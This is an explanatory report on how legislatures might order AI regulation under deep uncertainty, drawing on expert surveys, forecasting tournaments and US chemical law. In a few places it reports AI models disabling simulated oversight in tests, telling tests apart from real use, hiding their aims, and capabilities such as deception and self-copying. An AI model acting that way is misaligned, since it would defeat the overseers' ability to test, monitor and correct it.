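# Choosing which AI risks to regulate first under deep uncertainty

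## The decision and why the threats are deeply uncertain

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, agency rules and court judgments, all of which take time and skilled people. Setting priorities among AI risks means deciding which harms to address first, with what kind of rule, and when. Governments have faced the same choice with chemicals, biotechnology and the early internet. With AI, the technology changes while legislators deliberate, and experts disagree about which of its dangers are real. Much of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing software, drafting letters and answering medical questions.

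Suppose a legislature has time to pass one or two AI laws before its next election, and it hears eight warnings from witnesses. They say that criminals use AI for fraud, automated decisions in hiring or lending discriminate, and chatbots harm minors. They also say that AI will destroy jobs, make cyberattacks cheaper, help someone build a biological weapon, and concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and that humans may lose control of it altogether.

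The warnings rest on very different kinds of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to December 2025 on five of them, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

| Warning | What the evidence showed by December 2025 | What experts could not settle |
|---|---|---|
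| Fraud and other crime | Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices | How far physical obstacles still stop a novice |
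| Job loss | Studies in the US and Denmark found no effect on total employment; others found declines among early-career workers in exposed occupations | Whether new jobs will replace lost ones |
| Loss of control | Models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests | Whether such an event is plausible at all |

The table omits discrimination because the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to the areas where the science is least developed, so the omission is not evidence that discrimination matters less.

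### Which risk, which instrument, and when

Debates about AI law often mix the questions of which risk to address, which instrument to use, and when to act. For example, Representative Lori Trahan plans legislation under which independent experts would evaluate leading models against safety standards, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story. Her plan specifies an instrument, but the risks would be chosen later, with the standards, since a test for help with pathogens differs from a test for bias in hiring. Trahan's earlier draft with Representative Jay Obernolte included a three-year preemption of state AI laws, meaning that national law would displace them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three-year limit mostly concerns timing.

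Separating these questions matters because different objections need different answers. Someone who says it is "too early to regulate AI" may mean that nobody has shown the harm, that nobody knows how to write a workable test, or that the technology will look different in two years. Better data would answer the first objection but do little for the second. A legislator can also take biological weapons very seriously but oppose licences for AI models and prefer tighter control of laboratory materials. A single policy can also address several risks. For example, a reporting requirement, which is a duty to give information to a government body, could cover both cyberattacks and loss of control, so a legislature might agree on it before agreeing which risk is worse.

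### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insured houses. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unusual. Payment fraud is close to a risk in this sense because banks see a great many cases, though systematic data on AI's share of them remain thin. Loss of human control over AI is an uncertainty because there is no group of past civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves.

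Knight made two further observations that bear on AI. The first is that people judging a unique case still express their opinion as a fraction and then treat it as a real probability. An expert's "20% chance of catastrophe" is such a number. Knight also thought that a sensible person seldom treats a gamble as wholly isolated, except when it stakes a whole fortune or a life. A legislature that misjudges a fraud statute can repair it and do better with the next one, so its good and bad guesses will partly cancel over the years. Later good guesses could not make up for a mistake that led to human extinction.

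Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, traces disagreement about possible outcomes to different models of how the parts of a system affect one another. Warren Walker and colleagues place deep uncertainty at the far end of a four-level scale. At the second level, an analyst can attach probabilities to outcomes. At the third, the analyst can name a few plausible futures but not their odds. At the fourth, the analyst struggles to specify the model itself or knows only that something is missing. Fraud probably belongs near the second level and loss of control at the fourth, but a legislature still has to compare them.

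The clearest disagreement about outcomes concerns jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that general-purpose AI could do or assist with, but economists disagree about the effects. Some expect new work to offset the losses, as in earlier waves of automation. Others expect wages and employment to fall substantially if AI comes to do nearly every task more cheaply than people. The two groups use different models of the economy, and early data support both. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, while a separate study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

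Probability estimates vary most for loss of control and extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects second-hand estimates from well-known figures: 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Yoshua Bengio, 46% from Paul Christiano, above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a mean estimate of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, with individual answers from about zero to near certainty. Part of the spread arises because some of these people mean extinction and others permanent disempowerment, and many give no time frame. But these differences are unlikely to explain a range from about zero to 99.9%.

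One explanation is that some experts have not studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field suggests that this gap in knowledge affects their estimates. But the results would fit about as well if worried people were simply more likely to read the safety literature. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a legislature should not discount the sceptics on this evidence.

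The probability case also shows how deep uncertainty differs from Knight's concept of uncertainty. Yudkowsky, who puts the probability above 95%, is hardly uncertain, and neither is a colleague who puts it near zero. The legislature that has to hear them both is uncertain because they disagree.

Even if people agreed on every forecast, they would still disagree about values. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. President Donald Trump has offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. Two people could accept the same odds of disaster and growth and still take opposite sides, because they differ on how much present benefit to give up for protection against a future loss and on who should bear the burden. Polls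 can hide these differences. In a Quinnipiac survey that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that figure doesn't show what they would give up for them.

Such disagreements can stall decisions. In a presentation on these methods, Lempert warns that competing analyses can contribute to gridlock, with each side bringing its own forecast and arguing over the forecasts instead of deciding.

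### The evidence dilemma

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the wording, in which the danger of acting early was that measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". A premature rule would then waste effort. The 2026 version adds that a bad rule may stay in place. That is a greater harm, and its size depends on how easily a legislature can repeal the rule.

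Waiting does not by itself fix the shortage of evidence. Developers have reasons to withhold important information. Tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly, and by 2025 it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Reviews also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of task an AI agent could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019. At that pace, the task length reported in an annual review would be less than a third of the current figure by the time the next edition appeared.

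Loss of control is the hardest case. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that if the danger is real, preparing for it means solving technical problems and building the ability to test and govern AI, both of which take a long time. If progress were very rapid and AI systems commonly hid their aims, there might not be enough time for that work once the danger became clear. It also advised policymakers to weigh the cost of preparing for something that may never happen.

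In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, treat waiting as unacceptable for severe harms that foreseeable improvements in AI could cause. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) They defer risks that depend on abilities that cannot yet be foreseen, because a safeguard is much easier to design once people know how the ability arises. This division is sensible, but it relies on a forecast of what is foreseeable, which experts dispute. It also matters who makes the forecast, since a developer that defers a risk avoids the cost of addressing it.

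Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding "enough" evidence before acting can leave policymakers unable to act. They cite the tobacco company BAT, which campaigned to deny urgency and delay action on public health. They recommend starting with rules about process that bring facts to light, and leaving many of the substantive limits for later. The tobacco example shows that an industry can profit from doubt, but it is not evidence about whether any given AI risk is real. The recommendation is attractive partly because regulators can follow it before settling that question.

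### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described an older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design or use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

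*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains separately why knowledge of a technology's effects comes late and why control over it weakens. Knowledge comes late because the effects appear only once people use the technology widely and rearrange their lives around it. Control weakens because those people, and the firms that serve them, acquire an interest in keeping the technology as it is. AI is moving through this process quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% about half a year later. Some control disappears even sooner, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its developer has published the internal parameters for anyone to download.

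*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* contends that the control argument is not a true dilemma. The argument concludes that nobody can control technology, because at an early stage nobody knows what to change, and at a late stage change costs too much. That conclusion is too strong, since both premises are matters of degree. Early knowledge can be poor without being absent. Casper and colleagues cite early research on the ozone layer and global warming, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone detected it. Late control is usually expensive rather than impossible. A legislature can therefore address both problems by learning sooner and keeping later changes cheap.

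Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma overlap but differ. In Collingridge's dilemma, the technology becomes entrenched. Bengio and colleagues add that the law can become entrenched too, so a legislature that rushes to regulate before the technology is entrenched may end up with an entrenched law.

### Why the order matters

Sequencing is the order in which a government regulates risks and introduces different kinds of rules. It matters because legislatures can neither do everything at once nor freely revise everything afterwards.

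Congress cannot do everything at once. By mid-September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI. None of the eight warnings concerns electricity costs, but voters see their electricity bills every month, and Senator Chuck Schumer, the expected majority leader, has named energy costs among his priorities for 2027. Political attention follows what people feel and what has just gone wrong, so it may arrive suddenly and focus on the wrong risk. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome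 presidential opposition.

A shortage of expert staff is a second limit, and more money does not fix it quickly. The people who can judge whether a model helps with cyberattacks are often the same people a government would want to study loss of control. If the first law assigns them to write technical standards for one of these risks, their work on the other is delayed.

Early laws also change what later ones can do. A first statute defines terms, puts an agency in charge and gives companies rules to build their compliance around. A preemption clause has a more direct effect because it overrides state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms, give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the federal measure proved weak, states could no longer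 make up for it with their own laws.

Legislatures do amend their first attempts. The European Union, for example, revised its AI Act within about two years of publishing it, but kept the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The order in which laws are passed seems to constrain the structure of later rules more than their details.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the broadest law, the AI Act, which applies in part and will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025; timeline updated by its research service in October 2026). This year's amendment delayed some duties, eased others for smaller organisations, and widened the restrictions on intimate deepfakes (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). In the United States, California and New York have laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The outgoing Republican-led Congress declined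 to restrict AI. Democrats take control in January and plan bills on electricity costs, independent testing and liability, but Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters may instead try to attach AI provisions to the routine bills that Congress must pass each year.

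## Ranking AI risks by severity and by what a rule could achieve

The legislature with room for one or two laws needs a way to compare the eight warnings it has heard. It could ask many experts to score every risk on the same scale, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The legislature can learn a good deal from their results about which risks experts fear, but much less about where a law would help.

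### How 272 experts scored 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read one another's scores and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity keeps people from deferring to the most famous panelist, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements caused by misreading a definition. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three rounds.

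The 24 risks came from an MIT catalogue that sorted 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. Experts scored only the risks they said they knew about, so the number scoring each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
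|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The scale also covered eight other areas, including privacy and democratic norms, where "catastrophic" meant something like a global collapse of democracy. No level on the scale covers a loss of $50 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the minimum loss for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

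Experts scored each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies keep their present practices and add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second scenario vague, because a figure such as a share of national income would have anchored the answers without meaning much to anyone, so one expert may have pictured a disclosure law and another a treaty.

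Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Average severity was highest for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks (all 3.49 out of 5), followed by power centralization (3.47) and false information (3.44). "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI as a weapon. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

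The averages are too close to rank the risks. The chances of catastrophe differ more, from 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to 12.8% for false information, but the 95% intervals are wide, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization. Adding the 18 probabilities would not give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. The panel did not estimate that chance, and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

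The panel may also have leaned towards worry, because some experts nominated themselves and all of them scored risks in their own specialities, where people tend to be most alarmed. As a partial check, Saeri and colleagues showed every expert all 24 risks and asked which three concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose that category.

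### How the order changes when mitigation counts

Lawmakers care more about how much of a risk a law could remove than about how bad the risk is. The Delphi scores give a first hint, because each expert scored the same risk with and without mitigations. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures, most of which Saeri and colleagues rounded. "Misalignment" means AI systems that act against human goals, and is the closest entry to the legislature's warning about loss of control.

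| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall, in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | about 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | about 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | about 58% |

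Competitive dynamics has the lowest starting figure of the five but ties for the largest fall. Power centralization starts third and ends last. One panellist said it persists because the firms developing AI are often best placed to capture the benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse by technical means. Saeri and colleagues similarly conclude that competition policy and labour protections affect this risk more than anything a developer's safety team can do. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations.

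Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the fall as a measure of tractability, meaning how much of a risk a feasible rule would remove for the effort it takes. Experts may think the high-scoring risks are easier to reduce, or they may think the work has already begun. The fall may also reflect a risk's starting level, since a ten-point drop is possible from 21% but not from 8%.

If the reduction in a risk depended only on its starting value, each risk would lose roughly the same share of that value. The last column of the table shows that four of the five come fairly close to this, at 39% to 47%, so the gap between power centralization and weapons could easily be noise. Competitive dynamics is the exception at 58%. That result is also the oddest, since a national law cannot slow a foreign rival, and Saeri and colleagues list competitive dynamics among the risks that cross borders. Perhaps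 the 68 experts who scored it had international agreements in mind. A single legislature should not expect its own statute to achieve the full ten-point reduction.

The more basic limit is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk is. They acknowledge this and propose a further Delphi study on those questions.

### Why forecasting tournaments give much lower numbers

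In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people, nearly half of them "superforecasters" with a strong record on earlier questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year span by 2030. Superforecasters put it at 0.01% and AI experts at 0.35%. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the 0.35% estimate.

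Much of the gap comes from definitions. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was one million deaths. The Delphi panel could also rate a harm "catastrophic" with no deaths at all, if it caused a financial loss above $100 billion or the spread of authoritarian rule. Ordinary online crime could cause losses that large. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progressed slowly. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, so an expert who attributed most of the losses to AI could choose "catastrophic" without imagining a disaster.

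Forecasts in the same survey depended heavily on how the outcome was defined. When the institute asked about the death of more than 10% of humanity because of AI by 2030, the median expert said 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. When it asked about an AI-driven event that caused 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying that by the experts' 62% gives roughly 15%. That is in the range of the Delphi scores, but it is for a much milder event and for all AI risks together, so the Delphi panel still looks more pessimistic than the forecasters after allowing for definitions.

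A legislature has reasons to doubt both specialists and superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues concede that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do, and that their own panel may be badly calibrated. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and their 2022 forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both groups had underestimated AI progress on three standard tests. Forecasters who expected slower progress probably expected less danger too.

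More discussion may not settle the disagreement over how likely an AI catastrophe is. In a follow-up project in 2023, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics examined why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics' at 0.12%.

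The order of risks within one survey is probably more useful than the percentages, since everyone used the same scale. But that order still depends on how the scale equates different harms. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and on that view power centralization would rank much higher.

### Harm removed per unit of regulatory capacity

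Severity and tractability can go into a single score. A rule's priority is the expected harm it removes, divided by the regulatory capacity it uses:

priority = (expected harm × share the rule removes) ÷ capacity used

A legislature can score each risk by the expected harm a rule would remove per unit of capacity it uses. Expected harm is severity weighted by probability, and capacity is the staff, money and political effort that a legislature has to ration. Suppose the first risk has an expected harm of 100, and the best available rule would remove 5% of it using 10 units of capacity. Its score is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. The second risk has an expected harm of 30, but a rule would remove 40% of it using 6 units. Its score is 12 ÷ 6, or 2, so the legislature should start with the second risk even though its expected harm is smaller.

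That answer would reverse if the rule for the larger risk removed more than 20% of the harm instead of 5%, or if the expected harm were more than 400 instead of 100. Either change is about a factor of four, but the 2022 superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of 35 on the chance of catastrophe by 2030. When the harm is that uncertain, the score cannot produce a reliable ranking, though a legislature can still use it to see which number its decision depends on. Some decision rules don't use probabilities at all.

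The formula also works best when a legislature can pass many small rules, and many legislatures can pass only one or two. For example, a legislature with 10 units of capacity might choose between a small rule that removes 3 units of harm and uses 1 unit of capacity, and a large rule that removes 20 units of harm and uses all 10. The small rule scores higher, 3 against 2, but passing it leaves too little capacity for the large rule. The legislature gives up 20 units of harm reduction to get 3.

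The other weakness is that expected harm must mean the harm that remains after everyone else's efforts to prevent it. In Hadshar's account of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, 4% against 2.13%. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid such risks, superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Hadshar offers a plausible explanation, that they thought AI was underfunded. Hadshar also notes that if AI risk were completely intractable, it would not matter whether it was high or low.

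### What makes a risk tractable

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, describes when law can effectively address a harm. The cause must be clear enough to write a rule about. Defendants must be identifiable and within the law's jurisdiction, and a few large firms are easier to supervise than thousands of small ones. Officials must be able to check compliance. The agency also needs legal authority, technical skill and a budget, or even a well-drafted rule may go unenforced. The primer adds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so spending on detection may do more good than raising fines.

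Some harms from deepfakes are easier to regulate than others. Nearly every American state has banned non-consensual intimate deepfakes, and a federal law requires platforms to remove the images once someone notifies them. The victim can recognise the image, the platform is a known company, and anyone can check whether the image has been removed. Election deepfakes are harder to regulate because lawmakers must distinguish deception from parody. Federal courts have blocked laws in Hawaii and California because they could chill protected speech.

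Discrimination by automated systems is hard to regulate for a different reason. Employers and lenders are easy to find and lie within the jurisdiction, but compliance is hard to define because researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another. Chatbots that harm minors also come from identifiable companies, but those companies often control the only data on how children use their products, and many things besides a chatbot affect a teenager's mental health.

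Criminals who use AI are often anonymous or abroad, so a law aimed at them prevents little harm. In such cases, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest targeting the few firms further up the supply chain that make advanced chips or rent out computing power. It is also very hard to write a rule against loss of control itself, because there is no agreed account of how it would happen. But only a few companies build frontier models, so the laws in California and New York require them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Officials can easily check that a framework exists, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company follows it.

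Tractability therefore depends on both the risk and the rule, and a risk that looks hopeless under one rule may be manageable under another. Saeri and colleagues make the same point when they suggest that, if ordinary means could not reduce a catastrophic risk, governments might restrict deployment, pause development or help society adapt.

### Starting with the easiest

Some would go further and start with whatever is easiest to regulate. Chemical regulators faced the same choice with a much longer list. An agency that enforces a simple rule learns how to investigate AI companies, hire the right people and defend its decisions in court. Visible enforcement should also make later rules more credible, if Curl and Rozenshtein are right about certainty and deterrence. A legislature may find it easier to pass a second AI law if the first one works, and a failed attempt at the hardest problem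 could discredit the whole effort to regulate AI.

One argument against starting with the easiest rules is that Congress may not return to AI for years once its members feel they have dealt with it. Some rules are also easy to pass because they require little of companies, which therefore don't fight them. An easiest-first order can then leave rare, very large harms permanently at the bottom of the list, though acting late on these harms is often useless. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where damage is hard to reverse, and prevention requires acting before there is much experience to learn from.

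Easiest-first also doesn't account for the fact that tractability can grow. In the worked example, the larger risk scored 0.5 because the best rule removed only 5% of the harm. If a few years of testing and hiring raised that share to 20%, the two risks would tie. The present score leaves out the value of starting that work now.

Regulating easier risks first prepares officials for harder ones only if the skills transfer. Officials who police deepfake takedowns learn to handle complaints and deal with platforms, but they learn almost nothing about testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Officials who check companies' safety reports on cyberattacks would learn much more that applies to loss of control. So ease seems a good reason to choose between two rules of similar worth, but not to put off a grave risk indefinitely.

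### Present harms and catastrophic ones

The most bitter version of this argument pits harms that people suffer today against catastrophes that may never come. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The same article complains about whose fears count, since wealthy people in rich countries worry about the future while people in poorer countries bear much of the suffering already happening.

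The case for regulating present harms first is partly that there is better evidence about them. Courts can identify the victims of fraud and discrimination, and officials can measure whether a rule has helped and then revise it. For an unprecedented catastrophe, both the probability and the effect of a rule are guesses, and a large enough imagined loss could justify almost any measure.

The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, sums up the opposing principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Even the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% chance that AI kills at least 800 million people by 2030 amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, and the median expert's 1% under rapid progress amounts to 8 million. Low odds alone therefore cannot justify ignoring the risk. But a rule that removed a thousandth of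 the superforecasters' risk would save 80 expected lives, which a good law on an ordinary hazard might match. People who accept the same odds can still disagree about how much of the risk, if any, an available rule would remove.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk feeds hype and investment and gives technology executives a prominent role, which draws effort away from current problems. The paper questions this causal link, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction. It allows that distraction is possible if people discuss only future systems and openly play down present harms, or if executives use the subject to argue for self-regulation.

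Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Each treatment group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

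People who read about existential risk came to think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation or job losses. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. That difference did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where every group rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe.

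These experiments are good evidence of how people feel just after reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that they provide little evidence about legislatures, and that agendas, funding and regulators' attention could still shift. Committees have limited time for hearings, so one risk could displace another even if readers worry about both. It is mildly reassuring that California and New York each have a law on AI companions, the chatbots that act as friends or partners, as well as their laws on frontier models. Congress passes far fewer laws, so competition between risks may be sharper there.

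Public opinion is more likely to push legislators towards present harms than away from them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to mobilise the public on AI, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health raised more concern than extinction did. If that is right, keeping catastrophic risks on the agenda will take more deliberate effort than keeping present harms there.

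### Rules that reduce several risks at once

Legislators do not always have to choose between risks. One AI model can help with a cyberattack, write propaganda and speed up weapons research, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce all these harms. Saeri and colleagues give the examples of filtering user requests and protecting a model's internal parameters from theft. Their panel also gave general-purpose AI developers and governments the most responsibility for nearly all the risks, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. That supports putting duties on developers, since the most vulnerable people can do little to protect themselves.

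Present and future harms are also linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that social and political damage from today's AI could worsen other threats to humanity. If so, part of the value of a rule against present harms is that it makes catastrophes less likely. The paper describes mechanisms for this but doesn't estimate the size of their effects.

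The priority formula counts a rule's effect on every risk it reduces. Suppose a duty to report serious incidents removes 5% of a harm of 100 and 20% of a harm of 30, at a cost of 5. It removes 5 + 6 = 11 units of harm and scores 11 / 5 = 2.2, slightly above the score of 2 for the earlier rule against the smaller risk. With only one of these effects, it would score 1 or 1.2 and would not rank first. A legislature should therefore score rules as well as risks.

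The ranking should also subtract any harm a rule adds. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands often requires centralised power. A strict licensing system, for example, might reduce the risk of weapons while strengthening the few companies that could get a licence. If it removed 10 units of weapons risk but added 4 units of risk from centralised power, its net benefit would be 6 units. They also warn that a rule applied far up the supply chain is blunt. A model's knowledge of virology may help someone design a weapon or a vaccine, so a limit on the model affects both.

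Broad measures also have limits. Safeguards inside a model don't address unequal ownership of AI, which the Delphi panel rated among the hardest risks to reduce. Curl and Rozenshtein think it is a mistake to expect one omnibus AI bill to cover everything. They note that journalists describe Colorado's law on biased decisions and California's law on frontier models in the same terms, although the two laws have almost nothing in common.

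## Chemical regulation: how the order of work was set, and stalled

Since 1976, when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) to cover industrial chemicals, American chemical regulators have had to decide what to regulate first from a far longer list than an AI legislature faces. Other laws covered pesticides, food and drugs. Debate on the bill began in 1971 but stalled because industry and environmental groups both opposed it. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress agreed to several compromises as it was adjourning in an election year. The act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) broad powers on paper, but it treated chemicals already on the market very differently from new ones.

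### Old chemicals and new ones

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days in advance, but it did not have to test the chemical. Companies typically didn't, so EPA staff estimated toxicity from chemicals with a similar molecular structure. This review was weak, but it took place before the product had any buyers, and EPA could restrict production until it had enough data. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some action was taken to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, or about 11%. That figure somewhat overstates what the review achieved, because in over 1,600 of those cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes because it doubted that the chemical would earn back the cost of testing.

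About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the act did not require the agency to review any particular share of them. EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that the existing data were inadequate, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or reached people or the environment in substantial amounts. Those findings often required the kind of data that the tests would have produced. A single testing rule took 2 to 10 years. By 2005, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had internally reviewed about 2% of the 62,000. In 1998, it looked for public data on six basic properties of 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large volumes. Only 7% had data on all six, and 43% had none.

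EPA tried to avoid the problem by negotiating voluntary testing agreements, until a federal court ruled in 1984 that the act required a formal rule for some chemicals. A revised kind of agreement later covered about 60 chemicals. In 1998 the agency started a larger voluntary programme, in which companies began to supply basic data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals. Voluntary cooperation therefore promised data on many more chemicals than mandatory testing had. But companies declined to supply data on about 300 others, and data alone did not allow EPA to restrict a chemical.

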